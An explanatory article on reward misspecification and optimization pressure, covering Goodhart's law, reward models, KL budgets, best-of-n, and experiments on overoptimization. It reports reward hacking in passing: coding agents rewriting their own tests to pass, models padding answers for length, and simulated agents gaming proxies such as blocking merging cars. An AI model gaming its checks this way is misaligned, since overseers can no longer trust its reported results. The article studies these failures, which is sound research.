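# Optimization pressure and reward misspecification in learned systems

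## What are optimization pressure and reward misspecification?

Reward misspecification is a mismatch between what an AI system's designers want and the score they use to train or select it, where the mismatch changes which behaviour ranks higher. Optimization pressure is how strongly a process selects for high values of that score. The effect of a flawed score depends on this pressure. Tuning a system gently to raise the score often makes it better by any standard, but tuning it much harder for the same score can make it worse. Researchers study this effect mostly in language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots and coding agents, though it can arise wherever a measurable quantity stands in for something harder to measure.

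### How a model comes to be good at a score

A neural network is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, called parameters. To train one, engineers choose a loss function, which summarizes the network's mistakes on a batch of examples as a single number, the loss. They compute how the loss would change if each parameter moved slightly, adjust every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeat with new examples. This procedure is called gradient descent. The machine-learning researcher Sohl-Dickstein describes it as repeatedly updating the parameters so that the network performs better, and "better" here means only a lower loss.

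A language model first goes through this process on an enormous body of text, with a loss that penalizes bad predictions of the next word. The resulting model writes fluently but is a poor assistant. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model at this stage, completes a sentence about who was US president in 2006. The model gives the right name, then continues with text about gambling law, plant breeders' rights and the Gregorian calendar.

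Nobody knows how to write a loss function for "a helpful answer". Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert describes, instead learns a score from people's judgements. Engineers start with a model that can follow instructions, collect human judgements of its answers, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer. They then train the first model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

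The reward model is usually a language model itself, with an extra output that produces one number for a given prompt and answer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, built theirs this way from GPT-3 models. Its training data consists of pairwise comparisons: a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Turning such choices into scores takes an assumption about how scores produce choices, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

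P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. If two answers have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being the favourite. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's chance to 73%, and a lead of three points raises it to 95%. Engineers fit the reward model by gradient descent. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigned to the person's actual choice. If that probability was 73%, the loss is 0.31, and if it was 27%, the loss is 1.31. The next update adjusts the scores to reduce the loss.

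The formula uses only the differences between scores, so the scores have no natural zero, and adding ten points to every answer's score changes nothing. It also treats people's choices as noisy, and the noise can be considerable. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a large reward model in place of human judges and drew 300,000 labels at random with Bradley-Terry probabilities. Of these labels, 33.6% differed from the label a noiseless judge would have given. A reward model is therefore an estimate from limited and partly contradictory data, which are most informative about the kinds of answers people compared.

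There are two common ways to optimize against a reward model. In reinforcement learning, the language model (called the "policy") writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Engineers often subtract a penalty for moving too far from the reference policy, the model they started with. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score, without changing any parameters.

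*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes two widely used alternatives to human comparisons as a source of scores. Developers can have another AI model do the judging, or they can use a program, such as a suite of software tests or a checker for mathematical answers.

### True reward, proxy reward and the gap between them

The true reward is a score for what the designers want. Usually no one can write it down or observe it in full. The proxy reward is the measurable score used in its place during training or selection. It can come from a reward model, an AI judge or a test suite.

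Suppose a bus company wants its passengers to get where they are going, and scores its drivers on punctuality. Punctuality is a decent proxy, because a driver who knows the route and leaves the depot on time will score well and also please the passengers. But a driver who skips a crowded stop will score even better, despite ranking lower on the true reward.

The same thing can happen with coding agents. The designers want a working program and use the share of tests that pass as a proxy. An agent can raise that share by fixing the program or, if it can write to the test files, by changing the tests. Wang and colleagues list test rewriting among the known exploits in this setting. Similarly, if a model is tuned on human preferences and the people who compared answers tended to favour longer ones, padding will raise its score.

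Wang and colleagues define a proxy reward as misspecified when it ranks answers differently from the true reward. By that standard, a proxy that scores every answer five points too high is harmless, because it still ranks the answers in the right order.

The ordering has to hold for policies as well as for single answers, which is a stricter requirement. Suppose three possible answers have true rewards of 0, 5 and 10, and a proxy scores them 0, 1 and 10. The proxy ranks the answers correctly. Now compare a policy that always gives the middle answer with one that gives the best answer 40% of the time and the worst answer otherwise. The first policy averages 5 in true reward and 1 on the proxy, while the second averages 4 on both. An optimizer using the proxy would choose the second policy, even though its true reward is lower.

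Reward hacking is getting a high proxy reward by means the designers did not intend, as the bus driver and the test-editing agent do. Overoptimization is the range in which further gains in proxy reward bring losses in true reward. Many papers use the terms almost interchangeably, but either can occur without the other. An agent might cheat on a handful of tasks while its work as a whole is still improving. A chatbot's answers might also slowly get worse under training without any single identifiable trick.

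The general pattern is called Goodhart's law, which Gao and colleagues quote in its usual form: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The law does not specify how strongly one can optimize a given measure before this happens. Even to ask this question, one needs a way to quantify optimization pressure.

### Measuring the pressure

Engineers can increase optimization pressure by running more training steps against the same proxy, drawing more samples and keeping the best, or letting a system search deeper and score many possible plans before choosing one. They can also use a larger and more capable model, which may find high-scoring outputs that a smaller one would never have produced.

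These are hard to compare directly. It isn't obvious whether a thousand extra training steps amount to more or less pressure than picking the best of 64 samples. The usual common measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the optimized policy π and the reference policy π_ref:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = the average, over outputs y drawn from π, of log( π(y) / π_ref(y) )

For each output, the ratio is how many times more likely the optimized policy is to produce it than the reference policy. The formula averages the logarithm of that ratio over the optimized policy's outputs. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the two policies are identical, the divergence is zero. If the optimized policy produces only answers that together make up 1% of the reference policy's output, and keeps their relative frequencies, every ratio is 100 and the divergence is log 100, or about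 4.6 nats.

The divergence is appealing partly because engineers can estimate it from the probabilities that the two models assign to outputs, without knowing the true reward. A better reason to use it is that the comparisons behind a reward model often come from answers that the reference policy, or a model close to it, generated. Distance from the reference policy is then a rough guide to distance from the reward model's training data, and Wang and colleagues locate the proxy's breakdown in the regions that this data covered thinly.

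KL divergence also limits how much optimization can achieve, which is why people speak of a KL "budget". Aouad and colleagues work with a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. They prove that a policy within K nats of the reference policy cannot exceed the reference policy's average true reward by more than σ√(2K), whatever information guides it. Improving by two standard deviations therefore requires at least two nats, and improving by four requires at least eight. This is only an upper limit on improvement, and a policy that optimizes a bad proxy can diverge by the full K nats without gaining any true reward.

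For best-of-n sampling the divergence has a neat formula:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

To derive the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling from the reference policy, we give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1 according to its proxy reward, so that a single draw from the reference policy is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The best of n draws has a rank below t only if all n draws do, which happens with probability tⁿ, so its rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. A single draw's rank has density 1, so n·uⁿ⁻¹ is also the ratio inside the KL formula. The divergence is the average of this ratio's logarithm over the best draw, which is log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n.

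| Samples (n) | log n | (n−1)/n | KL in nats | Chance of outscoring a fresh draw on the proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.39 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 64 | 4.16 | 0.98 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,024 | 6.93 | 1.00 | 5.93 | 99.9% |

The last column is n/(n+1), the chance that the winner has a higher proxy reward than a new answer from the reference policy. Increasing pressure this way takes many samples. Once n is large, each doubling adds only about 0.69 nats, and Gao and colleagues reached roughly 10 nats when they went up to 60,000 samples.

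The formula is exact when the draws never tie, counting repeated answers as ties. Many papers used it without that condition until *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) showed that in general it is only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most produce the better output every time, which gives a divergence of log 2, or 0.69 nats, regardless of the number of samples. The formula gives 5.93 nats for 1,024 samples and keeps increasing as more are drawn. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) later extended the upper bound to a wider class of models, including ones with continuous outputs. The formula is close to the true divergence for long free-form answers, which seldom repeat word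 for word, but it can be far too high for yes-or-no questions.

A more serious weakness of KL divergence as a measure of pressure is that it doesn't compare well across methods or models. Gao and colleagues found that both the improvement and the later decline take far more KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n, and they advise against using it to compare the two methods. The divergence can rise when a policy changes in ways that don't affect the reward, such as favouring different phrases, while a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal and barely raise it. KL divergence is least suited to comparing models of different sizes, because a bigger model starts from a different reference policy. It works well for tracking one method on one model as the pressure increases.

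### The 2018 exchange

In mid-2018, two AI safety researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, argued about how far anyone could trust systems trained in this general way. They did so in the comments on Zhu (2018), *Paul's research agenda FAQ*, a guide to Christiano's research programme. The guide includes a small example of misspecification, in which one group of AI agents is asked to increase YouTube's revenue and gives a second group the subgoal of increasing views. The second group meets this subgoal by counting each view three times. The argument joined three questions that people more often treat separately: why learned components behave strangely under pressure from a powerful search, whether questions of value have several stable answers where questions of fact mostly have one, and why an accurate picture of the world would not by itself correct a wrong objective.

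## Why does a useful proxy fail when it is optimized harder?

Optimizing a flawed proxy harder can have three results. The true reward may keep rising, but more slowly than the proxy. It may stop rising or return to its starting level. Or it may fall below that level. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where overoptimization is merely useless, from a strong one, where it is harmful. The result depends mostly on how large the proxy's errors can get and whether they are related to what people value.

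### Ordinary noise

Suppose each possible answer has a true value V and a proxy score U = V + X, where X is an error. V and X are independent, and each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. An optimizer draws 1,000 answers and keeps the one with the highest U.

The sum of two independent standard normals has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages 3.24, so the winner's proxy score averages 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6. V and X have the same distribution and enter the sum in the same way, so for any given total, each accounts for half of it on average. The winner's expected true value is therefore about 2.3.

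The proxy overstates the winner's value by a factor of two, but the winner is still very good, since only about one answer in a hundred has a true value that high. Selecting on V directly would have given an expected value of 3.24. With a million answers instead of a thousand, the winner's expected proxy score rises to 6.9 and its expected true value to 3.4. Each tenfold increase in samples adds less than the one before, but the expected true value keeps rising. The same is true of a noisier proxy, though the gains are smaller. If the error has standard deviation s, the best of 1,000 has an expected true value of 3.24/√(1+s²), which is only 1.0 for s = 3.

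*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) calls this effect regressional and considers it unavoidable, since anyone who selects on an inexact measure selects partly for its errors. It is also fairly harmless. The option with the highest proxy score is still the best bet, although its expected true value is below 4.6. A proxy like this is safe to optimize as hard as one likes, but only if its errors have thin tails and are independent of the true value.

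### Enormous errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential. Extreme values are rare, but far more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the true values are still normal, but the errors follow Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom. This distribution looks much like a bell curve in the middle, but for large x the chance of an error larger than x shrinks only in proportion to 1/x³.

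Suppose an answer has a proxy score of 10. It might have a true value of 5 and an error of 5, or be an ordinary answer with an error of 10. With normal errors, the even split is much more likely. With the heavy-tailed errors, about one draw in 940 has an error above 10, but a true value above 5 still occurs only once in 3.5 million draws, so the answer is almost certainly an ordinary one with a large error.

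| Proxy score | Expected true value, normal errors | Expected true value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0.41 |
| 20 | 10.0 | 0.20 |

Up to a score of roughly 3, a higher score predicts a higher true value. Above that, a higher score mostly indicates a larger error. The best of 1,000 draws typically scores about 12 and has an expected true value near 0.35. The best of a million typically scores above 100, but its expected true value is about 0.03, hardly better than that of an answer picked at random.

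Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. If the proxy's errors are independent of the true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, then the expected true value of answers scoring above a threshold approaches the average over all answers as the threshold rises. "Catastrophic" in the title means that the optimization achieves nothing, not that it makes the result worse than the starting point.

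They also show that when errors are heavy-tailed, KL divergence is not a reliable measure of how far a policy can go wrong. In the example above, answers whose error exceeds 1,000 make up about a billionth of the reference policy's output, and their average error is about 1,500. Raising their combined probability to 1% increases the average proxy reward by about 15 and produces a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. The average proxy reward rises by about the same amount if answers whose error exceeds a million are given a combined probability of one in 100,000, but the KL divergence is then only 0.0003 nats. With a high enough error threshold, a policy can reach any average proxy reward while its KL divergence stays arbitrarily close to zero. The true reward barely changes, because the average of a normally distributed quantity can rise by at most 0.024 standard deviations when the KL divergence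 is 0.0003 nats. This part of the argument does not require the errors to be independent of the true value.

Kwa and colleagues point out that such policies are one family of high scorers among many, and that ordinary training with a KL penalty may well produce a different kind of policy. They looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and mostly found thin ones. On 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model, the scores of the reward model Starling 7B-alpha were close to normally distributed. The researchers then ran an automated search for strings of text that Starling would score too highly. A policy that used the best such string 1% of the time would diverge from its reference by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in reward, a very small gain for so large a divergence. The search covered a tiny part of the space, so more damaging strings may exist. Engineers can also rule out heavy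 tails by capping the reward, but the cap can itself be a misspecification. For example, a trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid a ruinous loss.

For thin-tailed errors that are independent of the true value, Kwa and colleagues prove the reassuring converse. As long as the true value has no upper limit, enough optimization can raise it without bound. Dropping independence is enough to break this. In their counterexample, V is standard normal, and the proxy is exact for every answer with V below −1 or above 1. Answers in between have normal errors with mean 0 and variance 4. At every level of true value the proxy is right on average. But only the mediocre answers have errors to lift them, so they take nearly all of the highest scores, and the true value levels off at 1 however hard the optimizer pushes. (The paper gives the limit as 0. It should be 1, because answers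 at the top edge of the band need slightly smaller errors to reach a given score, but the point survives.)

### Running out of information

A plateau can also have a duller cause. A reward model knows only what its training comparisons contain. Aouad and colleagues, whose limit of σ√(2K) on the gain from K nats appeared in the previous section, prove that the number of comparisons M imposes a second limit:

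gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to the prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. For all other answers, the best available guess is the average. If 2pM is 1,000, no policy can gain more than about 3.7 standard deviations, and optimizing beyond 6.9 nats cannot raise that limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.3.

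The bound assumes that the rewards of different answers are independent, so comparing answers gives no information about similar ones. Real reward models do generalize to similar answers. That could push the plateau further out, but it also means that the models score answers nobody compared, and those scores can be systematically wrong.

### Trading away what the proxy leaves out

If a proxy's errors are independent of the true value, selecting on the proxy cannot do worse on average than not selecting. A better answer is always at least as likely to clear a given bar as a worse one, so the answers that clear it are, on average, at least as good as the full set. True reward can fall below its starting level only if high proxy scores go together with low true value. Kwa and colleagues suspect that this kind of dependence explains why Gao and colleagues saw true reward decline under optimization,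 even though the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested had thin tails.

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) give a simple reason to expect this failure. In their model, people value several features of the world and always prefer more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one feature means less of another. The designers give an AI system a proxy that counts only some of these features, and the system keeps changing the world until it can raise the proxy no further.

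Their example is a service that recommends content. People care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true reward is the sum of the four. The limit on resources is that the squares of the four numbers may add up to at most 100. The proxy counts revenue and engagement, which are the easier ones to measure. Suppose the service starts with 1 each for revenue and engagement and 7 each for diversity and well-being:

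| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the system gives up a little diversity and well-being for a lot of revenue and engagement, and everyone is better off. By the end it gives up the last two points of diversity and well-being to gain 0.14 points on the proxy. The proxy omits diversity and well-being, so the system will give up any amount of them for any gain in the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that whenever the process converges, every omitted feature ends at its lowest possible value.

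That need not be a disaster, and their main theorem gives the exact conditions under which it is. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted feature must be able to fall very far. Under these conditions, optimizing any incomplete proxy can push the true reward below any given level. Diminishing returns are the usual reason the first condition holds. The more there is of a feature, the less value another unit of resources adds through it. In the example, the omitted features cannot fall below zero, so the damage is limited to about two points.

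Without diminishing returns, the loss can disappear. If the four features were limited by their sum instead of the sum of their squares, every trade would be one for one, and the true reward would stay the same whatever the system did. A proxy is also safe in this model if the system leaves the omitted features unchanged, because any gain on the proxy is then a real gain. If the system never wastes resources, a proxy built from the features that currently matter most will increase the true reward until other features matter more and someone has to update the proxy. If the system might waste resources, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch it off immediately.

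### Four ways for a proxy to break

In all the models so far, the proxy and the true reward are fixed in advance. Manheim and Garrabrant give a broader classification of the ways optimization can destroy the relationship between a measure and a goal. Besides regressional failure, they distinguish extremal, causal and adversarial failure, and note that several often occur together.

Extremal failure happens when optimization reaches a region where the old relationship no longer holds. The designers may have fitted too simple a model, such as a straight line that matches a gentle curve over the range they observed but departs from it further out. The relationship may also change. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for, so its readings stop predicting damage just when the prediction matters. The recommendation service is another example, because its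 proxy moves with the true reward early on and against it later. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats extremal failure as harder to anticipate than regressional failure, because behaviour changes sharply as a system is scaled up. Someone who knows the size of the noise can correct for regressional failure in advance, but ordinary data may not show where the relationship will break.

A proxy can fail just because the system optimizing it becomes more capable. The forum post *ALBA*, a critique of one of Christiano's proposals for training a series of ever more capable AI systems, describes a hypothetical reward that matches human happiness in all ordinary circumstances. A weak system stays within those circumstances and behaves well, but once it is strong enough to change the world drastically, the same reward leads it to disaster. Christiano answered that a system that picks a goal plainly at odds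 with human interests is already not trying its best to do what people want. He saw the remaining difficulty as the general problem of making machine learning reliable in new situations. His answer moves the problem from the choice of reward to the learning process, but a designer who has only a reward that fits ordinary cases still faces it.

Causal failure occurs when the measure is changed in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Students who learn more tend to get higher marks, but a teacher who alters the marks doesn't help anyone learn. The padded answers described in the previous section can also arise this way. Gao and colleagues point out that informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to reward length itself.

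In adversarial failure, another agent exploits the measure to pursue its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the possibly apocryphal story that British authorities in India paid a bounty for dead cobras, which encouraged people to breed them. Gao and colleagues thought the models in their 2022 experiments were too weak to exploit a measure this way. They warned that their results might not carry over to models that could, as coding agents that rewrite their own tests already can.

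### Proxies that no optimizer could exploit

A designer might hope to find a proxy that omits some detail but never misleads. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if the proxy reward and the true reward never rank two policies in opposite orders. A pair of policies that ties on either reward does not violate this definition.

"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean any of three rooms, an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and whose true reward is 1 point per room cleaned. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, it is unhackable, because no set of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. If the proxy counts only the attic, it is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms,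 but earns 1 point of true reward instead of 2.

Even the better proxy fails once the robot is allowed to act at random. A robot that cleans only the attic scores 1 on both the proxy and the true reward. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and tosses a coin to decide whether to clean the attic as well averages 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 in true reward. The first robot has the higher proxy score but the lower true reward, so the guarantee that held without randomness no longer holds.

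The previous section had three answers with true rewards of 0, 5 and 10 and proxy scores of 0, 1 and 10. A policy that mixes the best and worst answers matches the middle answer's true reward if it gives the best answer half the time, but it matches the middle answer's proxy score if it gives the best answer only 10% of the time. Any policy that gives the best answer between 10% and 50% of the time, and the worst answer otherwise, therefore beats the middle answer on the proxy and loses to it in true reward. The same argument works for every policy unless the two percentages always agree, in which case the proxy and the true reward rank all policies identically and the proxy has simplified nothing. The one exception is a reward that gives every policy the same score, which is useless for training.

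Skalse and colleagues extend the result to policies that choose their action from the current situation alone. It still holds if one considers only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are almost free of randomness. If the policies are instead limited to a finite list, with at least two that behave differently, there is always some unhackable proxy that is neither useless nor equivalent to the true reward.

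The paper concedes that its definition is very strict. It counts a proxy as hackable if any bad pair of policies exists, even one that no training process would reach. For example, a dishwashing robot's reward is hackable because some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, which is not a serious worry. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, uses a looser test for proxies that correlate with the true reward under the reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable only if the policy that maximizes it gets less true reward than the reference policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) also adopts this definition. The three-answer proxy is not hackable under the looser test, because the policy that maximizes it always gives the best answer. The proxy causes problems only if the optimizer stops before reaching that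 policy or cannot reach it.

### Where the two rewards part ways

Most proxies are therefore hackable in principle. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation of why optimization often helps at first and then does damage. It represents each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often the policy takes each action in each situation, with later steps counting for less. Together, the points fill a solid shape with flat faces and corners. A reward is a direction in this space, and a policy's reward is how far its point lies in that direction.

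We can picture the shape as a room with a sloping ceiling, and the policy as a balloon inside it. The proxy reward is the balloon's height. The true reward increases fastest in a direction tilted 60 degrees to the right of vertical. As the balloon rises from the middle of the room, each metre adds 1 to the proxy and 0.5 to the true reward. When it reaches the ceiling, which slopes upwards to the left at 20 degrees, it can gain more height only by sliding left. Each metre of sliding adds 0.34 to the proxy and subtracts 0.64 from the true reward.

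The balloon can no longer rise in a direction that also increases the true reward, even though the two rewards and the relationship between them have not changed. In general, the true reward can fall along a face only if the angle between the two rewards is larger than the slope of that face. A very accurate proxy is therefore safe on all but the flattest faces. Under steepest ascent, which always takes the direction of fastest proxy gain, the faces become flatter as the policy approaches the maximum, so the danger increases with optimization pressure.

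Any reward reaches its maximum at a corner of the shape. If the proxy is only slightly wrong, its maximum may be at the same corner as the true reward's, and then optimizing it fully does no harm. As the angle between the two rewards grows, the proxy's optimum stays at the same corner until the angle passes a critical value, then jumps to a different corner, so a small increase in misspecification can change the result completely or have no effect.

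Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the decline occurs by running 30,400 experiments in small artificial environments, such as grids and mazes of branching choices, with randomly generated pairs of rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. That figure depends on the environments and rewards used, so it is not an estimate for real systems, but it shows that a decline is not inevitable and does not require unusual conditions.

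The geometry also gives a rule for when to stop optimizing. If the angle between the rewards is at most θ, the true reward cannot fall as long as each unit of movement raises the proxy by at least sin θ times its maximum rate. In the room, sin 60° is 0.87, so the balloon should stop when it touches the ceiling, where the proxy's rate of increase drops to 0.34 of its maximum. The rule prevented a decline in every experiment, but stopping early lost 10% to 44% of the achievable true reward on average, depending on the environment. The rule also requires an upper bound on the angle, and so on how wrong the proxy might be. If the designers set this bound too low, the policy can lose as much true reward as it would without the rule.

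## How does true performance change as optimization increases in experiments?

Experimenters need a way to measure the true reward to tell whether optimization has gone too far. They define it themselves in a simulated environment, use a large reward model in place of human judges, or choose problems whose answers a program can check. In most of these experiments, the true reward rises at first, but whether and how soon it then falls varies considerably.

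### More capable agents in simulated worlds

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents in four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID-19, insulin dosing for a patient with type 1 diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed proxy rewards for these simulations. Some underweighted one of the designers' goals, some replaced a goal with a related quantity, and one measured the right thing over too small an area.

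In one traffic simulation, cars join a highway from a ramp and the agent drives some of them. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy is average speed. A small network learns to merge, which slows the other cars slightly. A larger network stops its cars on the ramp. This raises the average speed because the cars already on the highway, which are far more numerous, no longer have to brake, but the passengers on the ramp are stuck.

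Pan and colleagues mainly varied the size of the agent's network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000 depending on the simulation. They also varied three other things, each in one simulation:

| What they increased | Simulation | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network size | All four | Generally rose | Fell for 5 of 9 proxies |
| Training steps | Riverraid | Rose | Rose, then fell |
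| Precision of the agent's actions | Traffic | Roughly constant | Fell |
| Accuracy of the agent's observations | COVID-19 | No clear change | Tended to fall slightly |

For four of the five proxies that did harm, the true reward dropped suddenly at a particular network size, as it did when the cars stopped merging. Extrapolating from the smaller networks would have given little warning of the drop.

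Perhaps the least expected result is that better observations tended to lower the true reward slightly in the COVID-19 simulation. The agent in this simulation tightens or loosens social-distancing rules, and its proxy counts infections and the severity of the rules but omits the political cost. Testing more of the simulated population at random gave the agent a better picture of the epidemic. The comparison of network sizes suggests a likely reason why this lowered the true reward. The larger network imposed restrictions before hospitals filled up, which kept both intensive-care use and the average severity of the rules low but was politically costly because the public could see no emergency. Better testing would also help an agent impose restrictions early.

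Most of the proxies had a strong positive correlation with the true reward, even for fully trained agents, though the correlation was weaker than it had been early in training. Average speed in the merging simulation was the only proxy with a negative correlation.

In simulations, the true reward is known exactly because the researchers chose it. For the diabetes patient, the proxy is a medical measure of risk and the true reward is based on the patient's expected costs, at $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin. The larger network reduced the risk further but used more insulin, and the total cost went up. Whether that counts as a failure depends on whether the patient can afford the insulin. The failure rate of five out of nine therefore applies to these particular pairs of rewards, and is little evidence of how often real proxies fail.

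### A gold model in place of people

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every level of optimization, so Gao and colleagues instead used a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the answer with the higher gold score, and they trained much smaller proxy reward models on 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model. They set the starting policy's average gold score to 0 and measured gains in standard deviations of the gold score.

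The gold reward rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues described the curves in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Roughly, α is how quickly the gold reward rises and β is how quickly further optimization reduces the gains. The researchers chose these formulas because they fit the data, not because a theory predicted them, and the second can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. They chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the gold reward for up to 60,000.

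The peak is where the slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, and for reinforcement learning it is α − β − β log d. Setting each to zero and substituting the result back into the formula gives:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
| d at which all the gains are gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |

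Suppose that α is 1 and β is 0.2 for best-of-n. Performance peaks at d = 2.5, a KL divergence of 6.25 nats, where the policy is 1.25 standard deviations better than at the start. Reaching this peak takes about 1,400 samples. The gains are all gone at d = 5, or 25 nats, which would take about 200 billion samples to reach. With these values, best-of-n could waste samples but could hardly do much damage. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, since each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

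Plotting the gold reward against the proxy reward instead of the KL divergence makes the two methods look more alike, although reinforcement learning reaches a somewhat higher peak.

### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger proxy reward models did better. The coefficients changed smoothly between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, roughly with the logarithm of model size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy and let only β fall as the proxies grew, so a larger proxy hardly changed the early gains but made them last longer.

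More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than random guessing, which gives a loss of log 2, or 0.693. Training once on 2,000 comparisons reduced the average loss only to 0.686, and training on the same comparisons four times reduced it to 0.684. Training once on 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655, so the models were limited by the amount of data rather than by training time.

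Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues looked for one in September 2026. Their gold model, Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies are Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations and sampled 600 answers to each from a 4-billion-parameter model. This gave 300 pairs per prompt, or 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxies on anything from 600 comparisons to the full set, then ran best-of-n on 128 new prompts with up to 8,192 samples and recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy achieved at any n.

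This peak grew very slowly with the number of comparisons M. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak, compared with 80.3% for a line in √M and 57.1% for a line in M. A line in log M explained 99.0%, too close to √(log M) to tell the two apart. For the larger proxies, √(log M) fit better than log M when the labels were free of noise, but the evidence was mixed when they were noisy. The choice between the two makes little practical difference, because both functions are nearly flat once M reaches the hundreds of thousands. The pattern was much the same when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a reweighting of the sampled answers that approximates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

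The √(log M) form comes from the limit of σ√(2·min{K, log(1+2pM)}) on the gain in true reward, which the previous section introduced. Suppose σ and p are both 1, and the KL budget K is large enough not to matter:

| Comparisons (M) | log(1+2M) | Limit on the gain, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 7.09 | 3.77 |
| 300,000 | 13.30 | 5.16 |
| 600,000 | 14.00 | 5.29 |

Doubling the data from 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only 0.13 standard deviations. Doubling the limit itself would take more than 10²² comparisons.

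The experiments support the shape of this law better than the limit. Best-of-8,192 uses only 8.0 nats, which caps the gain at 4.0 standard deviations however much data there is. If p were 1, that cap would apply from about 1,500 comparisons, and the limit would stay flat from there to 300,000. Data is the tighter constraint up to 300,000 comparisons only if p is below about 0.5%. That is plausible when the comparisons come from 1,000 mostly unrelated prompts, but the experiments did not measure p. The law also fitted even though gold rewards did not follow the theory's bell curve in the four prompts the researchers examined.

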